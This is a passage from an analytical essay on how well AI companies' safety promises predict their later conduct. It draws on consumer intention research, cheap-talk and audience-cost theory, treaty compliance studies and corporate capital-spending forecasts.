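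The products also varied little in how new they were to buyers. Even blogging scored just below 12, the midpoint of the scale, and nothing in Alexander's data scored near 20. The corporate equivalent of a product near 20 might be a pledge to stop developing a profitable model, which would require a large change in behavior for very uncertain benefits.

### What happens as time passes

Alexander also estimated people's chance of buying in each month if they hadn't already bought. One month after the survey, a product's newness made no detectable difference to that chance. Over the following two months, the monthly chance of buying rose for the least new products and fell for the newest.

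This is compatible with the finding that intentions predict better over short horizons. Over a longer period, the total number of people who have bought can only go up, but people also have more time to change their minds or to make a plan if they had none. By analogy, a company that is three months late with a familiar kind of report may well still publish it, but we should be more worried if it is three months late with something it has never done.

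Alexander's explanation for the gap draws on construal level theory, a psychological theory about how people think about near and distant events. When an event is far off, people concentrate on what they would gain from it, and as it approaches they give more weight to practical difficulties. Suppose that benefits count double when someone makes a plan and costs count double when they reach the shop. A familiar product has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, and a really new one has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3. At the planning stage, both are equally attractive:

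familiar: (2 × 1) − 1 = 1  
really new: (2 × 2) − 3 = 1

In the shop, both look worse, but the new product looks much worse:

familiar: 1 − (2 × 1) = −1  
really new: 2 − (2 × 3) = −4

Similarly, a company might promise to hold back dangerous models while everyone at a summit is focused on the safety benefits, then reconsider once it has a finished model and a launch date.

The theory doesn't fit all of the results. It implies that follow-through should fall over time for every product, and more steeply for new ones, but follow-through rose for the least new products. Alexander acknowledged that something else must also affect follow-through.

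### Concrete plans and certainty

Perhaps people make more definite plans for familiar products. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer used the term "implementation intention" for a plan that specifies how and in what circumstances someone will act, and argued in 1999 that such simple plans have strong effects. Someone whose goal is to buy a television might form the implementation intention "I'll go to the electronics shop on Saturday morning."

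Alexander asked 107 business students whether they had thought about exactly where and when they would buy each product. Among the products they intended to buy, they had thought about this less for the newer ones and more for those they felt well informed about. The 79 students who returned about two weeks later had come across less information about the newer products in the meantime. They had also become slower to give opinions on the newer products, relative to the more familiar ones, which suggests that the newer products had slipped further from their minds.

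Differences in exposure to information did not explain why opinions faded. The study also didn't follow the students long enough to see whether those with a time and place in mind were more likely to buy. It therefore shows that novelty and vague plans go together, but not how much the vagueness contributes to people not following through. A similarly specific plan from an AI company would include the date of its first meeting with an auditor.

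Alexander concluded that intentions predict behavior less well when people are unsure how to evaluate what they plan to buy. But two of the four ratings in his newness score measure uncertainty about the product, so the result may partly reflect novelty. People can also be uncertain about a product while being certain they will buy it, as when someone says they "definitely will buy" a gadget without knowing what they will use it for. By analogy, a company may be determined to hire an auditor but have little idea what the audit will involve, and its promise is then less reliable than its confidence suggests.

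### Experience, habits and actual use

Morwitz's review lists experience with a behavior among the factors that affect how well intentions predict it. In Alexander's panel, people who already owned more of the 28 products found the ones they wanted less new, which is a small clue to why experience matters. A purchase that is a big step for one person can be routine for another. For a company, the comparable experience is having worked with outside evaluators, which should make an external audit a smaller step.

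People also predict their use of a product less accurately when the product is newer. Alexander and his coauthors found this by asking people who were within a week of getting a new technology how they expected to use it. Those who expected to use more features than average overestimated their use, and those who expected to use fewer underestimated it. Morrison's model of imprecise answers also implies that actual use will be closer to average than people predict, and in this study the effect was stronger for unfamiliar products. By analogy, we should be especially skeptical when a company expects an untried safety measure to transform how it works.

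Some buyers never use the product. Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *Habit slips*, surveyed consumers about products they had bought and fully intended to use. For a quarter of the products that went unused, people had slipped back into old habits. People were more likely to use a new product when they built it into an existing habit. A company could similarly hire an auditor on time but keep releasing models without waiting for the auditor's findings. To build on an existing habit, it could make the audit part of a release review it already holds for every model.

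## The case that past conduct and incentives predict better than words

Forecasters who think a company's promises add little to what they already know can rely on its record and incentives instead, even if they don't believe the company is lying.

### When past sales beat buying plans

The strongest evidence against relying on consumers' stated plans comes from a test of monthly household survey data from the Conference Board, an American business research group. *The accuracy of the Conference Board's buying plans index* (Lee, Elango and Schnaars, 1997) compared the data on buying plans with simple extrapolations of past sales over 177 months. The extrapolations were more accurate, and the researchers found very little support for using buying plans to forecast sales of durable goods.

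Armstrong and colleagues, who had found that intentions predicted better than past sales for cars and wireless service, tried to explain the disagreement by applying each study's method to the other's data. They applied one of their own corrections to the six Conference Board series, which covered new, used and all cars, and new, existing and all houses. Past sales still predicted better every time, even after adjustment for seasonal differences. They then applied the earlier study's method, which compares percentage changes in intentions and in sales, to their own data, and intentions still predicted better.

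The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Armstrong and colleagues suspected the Conference Board's sampling and its question, which allowed only "yes", "no" or "maybe". Nobody later asked the same households what they had bought, so the sales figures came from industry and government sources. This made it impossible to calculate how often people who said yes went on to buy, and the surveyed households may not have been typical of the country.

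The survey was also fairly small for this purpose, at about 3,000 households a month. If 5 percent of households planned to buy a new car, a sample of that size would include about 150 of them, and sampling error would typically make that number wrong by about 12, or 8 percent. By comparison, repeating last year's figure for French car purchases gave an average error of about 3 percent.

These explanations are plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues did not confirm them. They called for more research because the only two studies on the subject had conflicting results. If the crude question explains the result, AI companies' commitments have the same weakness, since most amount to a plain "yes".

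### Habits and rare decisions

Past behavior also predicts what individuals do, but how well depends on the behavior. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, reviewed 64 studies and found that, on average, intentions correlated more strongly with later behavior (.54) than past behavior did (.39).

The results changed when Ouellette and Wood separated routine behavior from rare behavior. Some studies covered things people can do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt or going to class. Others covered things people do once or twice a year in less predictable settings, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot. The table shows the weight each predictor received in an analysis that included both.

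| Type of behavior | Past behavior | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, in a stable setting | .45 | .27 |
| Rare, in an unstable setting | .12 | .62 |

A weight of .45 means that if two people have the same intention but their past behavior differs by one standard deviation, we should expect their later behavior to differ by .45 standard deviations.

Ouellette and Wood attribute the difference to habit. A driver who always wears a seat belt puts it on without deciding to, but giving blood takes a decision each time. *Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) cites several other studies with the same pattern. The exact weights are less certain, because they come from only eight studies of frequent behavior and six of rare behavior, and results varied a lot within each group.

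Companies have routines too. If a developer has published a safety report with each of its last ten models, that record is probably a better guide to whether it will publish one with the eleventh than its promise to continue. But no company has a routine of pausing development. If the analogy with individuals holds, past conduct doesn't always predict better than words, and we should give more weight to what a company says about a pause than to its past behavior.

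The US Department of Commerce used to survey firms about their planned capital spending. *Economic Commentary* (1990), a publication of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported that the annual plans were relatively reliable but that the quarterly ones were often less accurate than other inexpensive forecasts. Firms had less reason to exaggerate in a government survey than a company has when it makes a public promise.

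### Companies gain from being believed

A blood donor who tells a researcher they will donate again gains almost nothing from being believed, but an AI company that makes a safety promise can gain a lot. Governments may decide not to regulate it, and researchers who worry about AI risk may agree to work there. The company gets these benefits when people believe the promise, which can be years before it has to follow through.

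Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the sender. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much information such messages can convey when the sender and the listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose a company knows how likely it is to keep a promise, while the public considers every chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The public wants to estimate that chance accurately, but the company wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. The company can't credibly announce an exact number. If people believed exact numbers, a company with a 50 percent chance would say 60, and people would soon learn to discount what it said.

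Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose companies with less than a 30 percent chance say "we will try" and the rest say "we will". The public's best estimate is the middle of each range, which is 15 percent for "we will try" and 65 percent for "we will". A company with a chance of exactly 30 percent would like the public to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. Companies below 30 percent prefer an estimate of 15 and companies above it prefer 65, so none gains by switching messages.

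The more companies want to exaggerate, the less the public learns from their words. If they want the public's estimate to be 20 points too high, the dividing line falls to 10 percent, and hearing "we will" raises the estimate only from 50 to 55 percent. If they want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, they all say "we will" and the public learns nothing.

This is a strong argument for looking beyond what AI companies say, because it applies even to companies that intend to keep some of their promises. If a company would use the same words whether or not it meant to keep a promise, the public can't tell which promises it means to keep.

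### When keeping a promise pays

If words convey little, a forecaster can ask whether it would be in the company's interest to comply. Under a simple rule, a company keeps a promise if:

cost of keeping it < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + expected loss of reputation

The loss of reputation includes anything the company would lose because people trust it less, such as customers, staff or political goodwill. It is an expected loss, so it is smaller if outsiders are unlikely to notice the breach.

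Companies usually face no penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. Even where California's Senate Bill 53 requires a company to follow its published safety policy, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated voluntary commitments by leading developers as having the weakest institutional design, though the ratings are one analyst's.

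The table applies the rule to three promises. It uses the $1 million maximum as the size of the penalty. The other figures are invented and based on an assumed 50 percent chance of a penalty for a visible breach and 5 percent for a hidden one.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Expected penalty | Expected loss of reputation | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | $5 million | $0.5 million | $20 million | Yes |
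| Run an internal check that outsiders can't see | $5 million | $0.05 million | $2 million | No |
| Delay a major model by three months | $2 billion | $0.5 million | $300 million | No |

The example's $2 billion cost of delay is plausible. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $5 billion a quarter, so losing two-fifths of one quarter's revenue would cost it $2 billion. For the delay to be worthwhile, the expected loss of reputation would have to be almost seven times as large as the example assumes.

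The auditor and the internal check cost the same, but the company keeps only its promise about the auditor, which outsiders can observe. A forecaster who sorted promises by cost alone would not predict that difference.

A public promise can change a company's decision even if the company acts entirely out of self-interest. A company that had never promised to hire an auditor would lose much less reputation by going without one, and might decide that saving $5 million was worth it. But a promise changes the decision only when the cost of keeping it is fairly small compared with the reputation at stake, which is unlikely if keeping it means a long delay to a major product.

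### Why high compliance can mislead

Companies can do this calculation before they promise anything, so we should expect them to make mostly promises that are easy to keep. Suppose a company keeps every easy promise and breaks every hard one. If it makes nine easy promises and one hard one, its compliance rate is 90 percent, but a forecaster who gives it a 90 percent chance of keeping its next hard promise will be badly wrong.

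Political scientists have debated the same problem with international treaties. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that governments generally complied with treaties despite little enforcement. They concluded that most violations came from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or unexpected changes, and that negotiation and technical help would work better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They compared that reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her orchestras may have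 switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires almost no change can have excellent compliance without enforcement.

In a model of two countries that each start with 100 percent tariffs, deeper treaties need more enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the agreed cuts get larger. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each country must be ready to punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

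The history of treaties gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union complied with the interim agreement from their first strategic arms talks, but it froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level and let both sides improve their weapons. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and several countries violated it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan's violations were more systematic.

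Later arms treaties are an exception, since they required deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues acknowledged such agreements but found them hard to interpret, because after the Soviet Union collapsed, much of the cutting might have happened without the treaties.

By this argument, we should look at how each safety commitment changed an AI company's behavior before counting how many commitments the company kept. We would learn most from a case where a company gave up something valuable because it had promised to.

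### Whether safety frameworks survive inconvenience

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht applied the argument from incentives to AI safety frameworks in July 2024. They wrote that these frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts.

Skeptics of AI companies' safety commitments argue that financial pressure will override them. Staying among the leading developers requires enormous spending on computing power, and the investors and technology companies that pay for it expect a return. On this view, a developer that let safety promises reduce its profits would lose this funding to a less cautious competitor, so even a company whose founders care most about safety would have to behave like one that maximizes profit. Managers can drop a safety framework when it threatens those profits, because it is an internal policy that no outsider can enforce.

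Hermle and Leicht doubted that public pressure would enforce the frameworks, partly because Meta had none at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it. That example is weaker now, because Meta had already signed the Seoul promise to publish a framework and later did so. But publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, so Meta's compliance doesn't test their main claim, which is about what happens when following a framework requires a large one.

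Anthropic provided a better test when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original framework, said the framework had also created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Hermle and Leicht's prediction came before the event, and the company's explanation closely matches the mechanism they described.

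One case doesn't establish that every framework will turn out the same way, and "inconvenient" is vague enough that almost any abandoned promise would fit. To test the claim properly, we would have to say in advance how inconvenient a promise must be before we expect a company to drop it. We would also have to count the times a company kept a very inconvenient promise, since kept promises may attract less attention than broken ones.

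Dropping a framework may be harder for a company than Hermle and Leicht suggest. The company looks untrustworthy to its staff as well as to the public, and it has to reorganize the teams that carried out the framework. A framework can also be useful even if a company can break it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, whose author has helped to develop the idea, argues that even preliminary frameworks make a pause more likely if a company can't put protections in place quickly enough, though it adds that voluntary frameworks are no substitute for regulation. Hermle and Leicht would agree about regulation, so the dispute is over how much a framework raises the chance of a pause, say from 5 percent to 6 percent or from 5 percent to 30 percent.

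### What promises can still tell us

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticizes economists for sometimes assuming that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and at other times that nobody should ever believe it, and it rejects both assumptions. A company knows things that outsiders don't, such as how close its safeguards are to completion, and its statements can reveal some of this.

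Online bargaining provides evidence of this. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of negotiations in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less to sell quickly. A patient seller could just as easily list at $300 instead of $295, but has no reason to invite low offers.

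The wording of a safety commitment could work in the same way. A company that says it "will stop development" may attract safety-minded staff but worry its investors. If a company that doesn't expect to stop cares more about the investors, it will choose weaker wording, and the difference in wording will help predict which companies would stop. But if firm wording brings only benefits, every company has a reason to use it, whether or not it expects to stop.

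Repeated dealings can also make it expensive to break a promise. Downs and Jones note that scholars of international relations have long argued that concern for reputation helps keep countries to their agreements. Suppose a company can save $50 million by breaking a promise but expects to lose $10 million a year in business indefinitely because people no longer trust it. If it discounts future money by about 10 percent a year, the lost business is worth about $100 million today, so it should keep its word.

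If the company thinks only the next three years matter, the lost business is worth about $25 million, and breaking the promise becomes profitable. An AI company that expects the next few years to decide which developers survive may therefore care less about its reputation than an established carmaker would. But it might care more if it needs to raise money or win government contracts during those years.

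One weakness of forecasting from incentives is that the forecast is sensitive to things outsiders rarely know, such as what a delay would cost a company or how much its managers value being trusted. Downs and colleagues admit that such preferences are very hard to observe directly. Suppose we estimate that breaking a promise would cost a company $300 million, and that the cost of keeping it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 billion. If the company keeps the promise only when that costs less than breaking it, the chance of compliance is 30 percent. If breaking it would actually cost $600 million, the chance is 60 percent, and we may have no good way to tell which figure is right.

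It is also easy to explain any outcome afterward by saying that a kept promise must have required little sacrifice and a broken one a lot. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down, before the deadline, how much sacrifice each promise would require.

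## The case that stating a commitment changes later conduct

On the third view, a promise can change what a company does. A company with only a vague interest in outside audits might sign an accord, assign someone to carry it out, and end up hiring an auditor it otherwise wouldn't have. Forecasters who correct stated plans and those who study incentives both treat a promise as evidence of what the company was going to do anyway.

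Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of individuals, and much of it concerns the question-behavior effect, in which people sometimes change their behavior just because a researcher asked what they planned to do. Answering such a question is a weaker commitment than making a promise.

### How a question can change a purchase

*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. In their car study of more than 40,000 people, the question raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35 percent, according to *When Questions Change Behavior* (Levav and Fitzsimons, 2006). If 10 percent of households would have bought a car anyway, at least 13.5 percent bought one after being asked. A forecaster who applied the survey results to the whole country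 would therefore predict far too many sales.

An effect of this size could explain why households in Juster's 1964 experiment bought more cars than they had predicted. They had predicted a purchase rate of 12 percent, and the actual rate was 17 percent. If the questions raised purchases by 35 percent, the rate without them would have been about 12.6 percent, close to the prediction. This is speculation, since every household in the comparison had answered questions about buying.

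Asking people repeatedly had a different effect from asking once: it made those with little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004), in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, tested why asking people about their intentions changes their behavior. They gave 285 students information about five unfamiliar Canadian candy bars and asked some of them whether they would try a Canadian candy bar in general. The question made students more likely to choose bars they viewed favorably and less likely to choose ones they disliked, provided those opinions came easily to mind. It seems to have strengthened preferences they already had.

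Levav and Fitzsimons argue that the effect also depends on how easily people can imagine the behavior. In their study, business students who were asked how likely they were to floss over the next two weeks later reported flossing 6.25 times on average. The average was 4.11 for students asked about reading instead of flossing, and 4.23 for students asked to predict a classmate's flossing.

### Later estimates are smaller

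Later reviews pooled many such experiments. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests covering nearly 55,000 people. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 health trials with about 104,000 people.

Both reviews measure effects in standard deviations, which are hard to picture. The last column of the table converts them to the rough percentage of people who would act after being asked a question, if 20 percent would have acted without being asked.

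| Studies | Effect | Share who act |
|---|---|---|
| Wood: all tests | .24 | 28% |
| Wood: all tests, corrected for unpublished studies | .15 | 25% |
| Wood: consumer behavior | .34 | 32% |
| Wood: questions about intentions only | .12 (could be zero) | 24% |
| Wood: studies outside the laboratory | .17 | 25% |
| Miles: all trials | .06 | 22% |
| Miles: trials without a preregistered plan | .09 | 23% |
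| Miles: trials with a preregistered plan | −.02 (could be zero) | 19% |

The last row, which covers preregistered trials, deserves a lot of weight because these researchers published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results. Only six trials were preregistered, but they included more than half of all the participants. The largest sent about 20,000 people a questionnaire on bowel cancer screening with the usual letter, sent a similar number only the letter, and found no increase in screening.

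The preregistered trials don't refute the findings on cars and computers, because those trials didn't study purchases. The field experiments in *Mere Measurement Plus* also found that surveys raised customers' spending. In one, customers whose survey began by asking what had gone well spent 8.25 percent more over the following year than customers whose survey left that question out. But that question was about the past, so people can change their behavior after a survey without stating a plan.

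The effect may also fade. Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir, in *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect*, cite an earlier study in which a rise in repeat purchases decayed rapidly. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects when more time passed between question and behavior, and when the behavior was difficult. If any of this carries over to companies, a promise should do more to bring about an audit due this month than a costly pause several years away.

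Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues call it robust across contexts in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, but note that many explanations have been proposed. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations, including Levav and Fitzsimons's. Across the studies they reviewed, the effect was smaller for behaviors that seemed easier to imagine.

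### Self-generated validity

Self-generated validity is the strengthening of the link between intention and behavior that results from asking people about their intentions. For example, a survey could make keen people more likely to buy and reluctant people less likely. Intentions would then look like better predictors than they are, even if total sales stayed the same.

To measure how stating an intention changes later behavior, we need to know how well intentions predict the behavior of people who were never asked about them, but we don't know what those people intended. In *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz dealt with this by estimating people's intentions. They first used survey answers to work out how intentions varied with facts known about all the consumers in the study, such as past purchases. From those facts they estimated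 each consumer's "latent intention", the intention held before any survey. They then compared how closely latent intentions matched later purchases among surveyed and unsurveyed consumers.

A simplified version of the second step is:

chance of buying = a + b × intention + c × surveyed + d × (intention × surveyed)

Here "surveyed" is 1 for people who answered the survey and 0 for everyone else, and intention is measured in points above or below the average. c is any effect the survey has on all respondents equally, and d is the extra weight on intention among respondents. Self-generated validity means that d is positive.

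Chandon and his coauthors applied their model to three large field studies, covering groceries, cars and personal computers. On average, the correlation between latent intentions and purchases was 58 percent greater among surveyed consumers than among similar non-surveyed consumers. In one study, self-generated validity accounted for the survey's entire effect on behavior.

In three studies of purchases, the correlation between estimated intentions and behavior was 58 percent higher among surveyed consumers than among those nobody had asked, so intentions explained about two and a half times as much of the variation in the surveyed group's purchases. The average correlation of .53 that Sheppard and colleagues found between intentions and behavior also comes from people who had stated their intentions. If asking inflated that correlation by 58 percent too, it would be about .34 for people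 nobody asked, and intentions would explain 11 percent of the variance in behavior instead of 28 percent. This is only an illustration, because the 58 percent comes from just three studies, all of purchases, and relies on estimated intentions.

### Why a conversion rate may not transfer

Suppose a third of consumers are keen on a product, with intentions 40 points above average, and the rest are 20 points below. Let a be 20 percent, b be .3, c be 0 and d be .2. The model then gives these chances of buying:

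| | Not surveyed | Surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Keen consumers | 32% | 40% |
| Other consumers | 14% | 10% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% |

A company that forecasts total sales from its survey gets the right answer. But if it sent samples to 1,000 keen consumers who never took the survey, and the samples had no effect, it would expect 400 of them to buy, but only 320 would.

The same problem could affect conversion rates for AI companies. The 63 percent rate for safety frameworks comes from companies that had made their promise at a summit, and METR was keeping a public list. If the promise and the attention raised that rate, it is too high for a company that has only told its staff it plans to write a framework, and it may be too high for a promise that nobody is tracking.

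### How a promise could change a company

A question about a candy bar can plausibly affect a student's choice by making the candy bar come to mind more easily. A company has no single mind to prompt, so if promises change what companies do, they must do it in other ways.

Stating a commitment can change a company's later conduct by leading it to hire staff who will defend the commitment. Suppose a company signs an accord in September and appoints a head of external audit in October. By spring, dropping the promise would mean cutting that person's team, which they would have a strong reason to oppose. A budget has a similar effect, because once managers have set money aside for an audit, someone has to decide to cancel it. An internal deadline turns a general aim into a task that is late if nobody does it.

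A company that sets up the internal team and board committee described in the White House accord gives their members a reason to press for the accord's other terms. The promise changes less at a company that already had both. Staff can also fail to persuade the company to keep a commitment. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge after following its framework for more than two years.

People can also cite a written promise. An engineer who wants to delay a release for testing has a stronger case if the company has promised in writing to test every model first. A journalist who knows that six companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December can ask each on 1 January whether it did.

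In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home that they would have kept by never making the threat. He called this loss "audience costs". The prospect of it makes the leader less likely to back down and the threat more believable. For an AI company, the audience could be employees, customers, investors or officials.

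The evidence on audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, because they want to keep their options open. Companies can also keep their options open through loose wording. For example, xAI said it "may utilize" certain procedures, so it would be hard to accuse the company of backing down if it didn't use them.

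There is much less direct evidence on organizations than on individuals. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) studied banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing social and environmental risks when financing large projects. They described a "creeping commitment", in which the standard gradually came to bind banks that may at first have adopted it largely for show. This is close to what the third view predicts, but the study relied mainly on the accounts of people involved, and it can't show what the banks would have done without the standard.

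### How a promise can lead to less action

Stating an intention can also lead people to do less to carry it out. In 2009 Peter Gollwitzer and three colleagues reported experiments on people who wanted to become a certain kind of person, such as a lawyer. They worked less hard toward that goal when someone else had noticed their intention to pursue it. The researchers proposed that being recognized as a future lawyer already gave people some of what they wanted. A company that wants to be seen as responsible might similarly get much of the benefit on the day it signs an accord. Critics of industry pledge programs have made a related complaint.

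A promise might also make a company laxer elsewhere. Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. A 2015 review of 91 studies found an average effect of .31 standard deviations, though a later reanalysis concluded that publication bias had inflated it. In a company, managers who hire an auditor might then feel entitled to shorten the company's own tests. That is plausible, but a laboratory effect of uncertain size in individuals is weak evidence that companies behave this way.

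Another problem is that a company can avoid acting on a conditional promise by deciding that the condition hasn't been met. Suppose a company has promised to pause if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a pause would cost it $2 billion, and the test results are ambiguous. Before the promise, its researchers could report that the model might be dangerous without automatically triggering that loss. Now their managers have a strong reason to prefer the conclusion that the model is safe. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic. The company could keep a perfect compliance record while its risk assessments got worse.

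More precise tests and outside evaluators would reduce this pressure by making it harder for the company to choose the convenient interpretation. Without them, firmer wording could make the problem worse, because admitting that a model has crossed the threshold would have worse consequences for the company.

### Separating cause from selection

Companies that make promises may behave differently from other companies because they were different to begin with. Suppose ten companies are considering an accord. Six already plan to hire an auditor, so they sign, and all six hire one. The other four have no such plan, and they neither sign nor hire one. Signing perfectly predicts which companies hire an auditor, even though it didn't cause any of them to do so.

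Audience costs make this harder to untangle, because the same cost that pushes signatories to comply also keeps out the companies least likely to.

The cleanest test would take companies that are all willing to promise and choose by lottery which do so now and which wait a year. Any difference in behavior during that year, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the promise. But there are very few leading AI developers. With six companies, three in each group, the clearest possible result would be that all three companies that promised hired an auditor and none of the others did. If promises had no effect and three of the six were going to hire one anyway, that split would still occur one time in 20.

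Without a lottery to decide which companies sign, we could compare how signatories and similar non-signatories change over time. Suppose the share using outside evaluators rises from 50 to 80 percent among signatories after an accord, and from 20 to 35 percent among the others. The signatories' lead grows from 30 points to 45, so at most 15 points look like an effect of signing. Attributing even those 15 points to signing assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if companies sign when they are about to change anyway.

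For a single company, the order of events can help show whether the promise changed its conduct. If one of the six was already negotiating with an auditor before it signed the accord on 29 September, the promise probably does little to explain the audit. The case for an effect would be stronger if the company had no plans for an audit in the summer, approved a budget for one in October and cited the accord as the reason.

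## How often companies carry out the plans and pledges they announce

Researchers have checked what thousands of companies in other industries did after announcing a plan or a pledge, though no study has randomly assigned AI developers to make promises. Plans are the simpler case, because companies usually have less reason to overstate them. A firm that reports its spending plans to a statistics office gains almost nothing by exaggerating, while one that announces a climate target may win praise the same day.

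### What purchasing staff say and what their firms buy

Marketing researchers have asked businesses, as well as consumers, about their intentions. Söderlund, Vilgon and Gunnarsson (2001), in *Predicting purchasing behavior on business‐to‐business markets*, concluded that a business's stated intention to buy from a supplier again may be a poor predictor of whether it does, and that its past purchases may be a far better one. They advised caution where organizations constrain the person making the decision.

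Two of the three researchers, Söderlund and Vilgon, had published detailed figures from one supplier two years earlier in *Customer Satisfaction and Links to Customer Profitability* (1999). They followed 418 customers of a European paper wholesaler. In July 1995, interviewers phoned the wholesaler's contact person at each customer and asked whether the firm was likely to choose the same supplier next time, on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". The researchers then matched the answers to the wholesaler's sales records.

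| Later purchases | Correlation with stated intention | Correlation with the same measure in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders, 1996 | .11 | .96 |
| Number of orders, 1997 | .12 | .89 |
| Tons bought, 1996 | .06 | .97 |
| Tons bought, 1997 | .11 | .78 |
| Amount spent, 1996 | .08 | .96 |
| Amount spent, 1997 | .11 | .84 |

At best, stated intentions explained a little over 1 percent of the variation in later purchases. Past purchases never explained less than 60 percent.

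However, this comparison puts stated intentions at a disadvantage. The interviewers asked customers whether they would come back, but the researchers measured how much they bought. A large printing firm buys more paper than a school even if both answer "definitely", and customers in this sample varied widely in size. The ten most profitable of the 418 generated a quarter of the profit. Most customers also answered near the top of the scale, which left little variation in the answers to use for prediction.

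A better test would be whether the customers who said they would return did so. The number of customers still buying fell 8 percent in the first year and another 11 percent in the second, leaving about 82 percent in 1997. Söderlund and Vilgon found no significant difference in satisfaction between those who left and those who stayed, but they did not compare the two groups' intentions.

They also suspected that some contacts had little influence over purchasing or had changed jobs since the survey. Armstrong's condition that the respondent must be the decision-maker is evidently harder to meet in a company than in a household.

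### Correcting firms' spending plans

Surveys of capital spending ask firms for an amount of money, which makes their plans much easier to compare with what they later spend. Australia's official statistics agency asks firms every quarter what they have spent on buildings and equipment and what they expect to spend. It publishes seven figures for each financial year (July to June). The first appears in February, about four months before the year starts. The fourth, in November, is the first to include some actual spending, and the seventh, in the August after the year ends, is the final total.

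A realisation ratio compares one of the earlier figures with the final one. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009) defines it as:

realisation ratio = actual spending ÷ expected spending

If the ratio of actual to planned spending is 1.2, firms spent 20 percent more than they had planned. A forecaster corrects a new plan by multiplying it by the ratio expected for that year.

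Australian firms first planned to invest A$148.0 billion in 2025–26, according to investingLive's *Australian Q3 headline capex -0.2% q/q (expected +0.8%)* (2025). They ended up investing A$210.0 billion, according to the financial news service Newsquawk. Their first plan for 2026–27 was A$158.4 billion, according to investingLive's *Australia Q4 capex beats expectations as renewable investment lifts outlook* (2026). Multiplying that plan by the 2025–26 ratio of actual to planned investment (210.0/148.0, or 1.42) gives a forecast of A$225 billion for 2026–27.

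The ratio moves toward 1 as the year goes on, so the right ratio for each plan depends on its stage. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, September 2026* (2026) gives the fourth plan for 2026–27.

| Plan | 2025–26 plan (A$ billion) | Realisation ratio | 2026–27 plan (A$ billion) | Corrected forecast (A$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
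| First (February before the year) | 148.0 | 1.42 | 158.4 | 225 |
| Fourth (November) | 191.3 | 1.10 | 223.7 | 246 |
| Fifth (February) | 199.3 | 1.05 | Not yet published | |
| Sixth (May) | 207.6 | 1.01 | Not yet published | |

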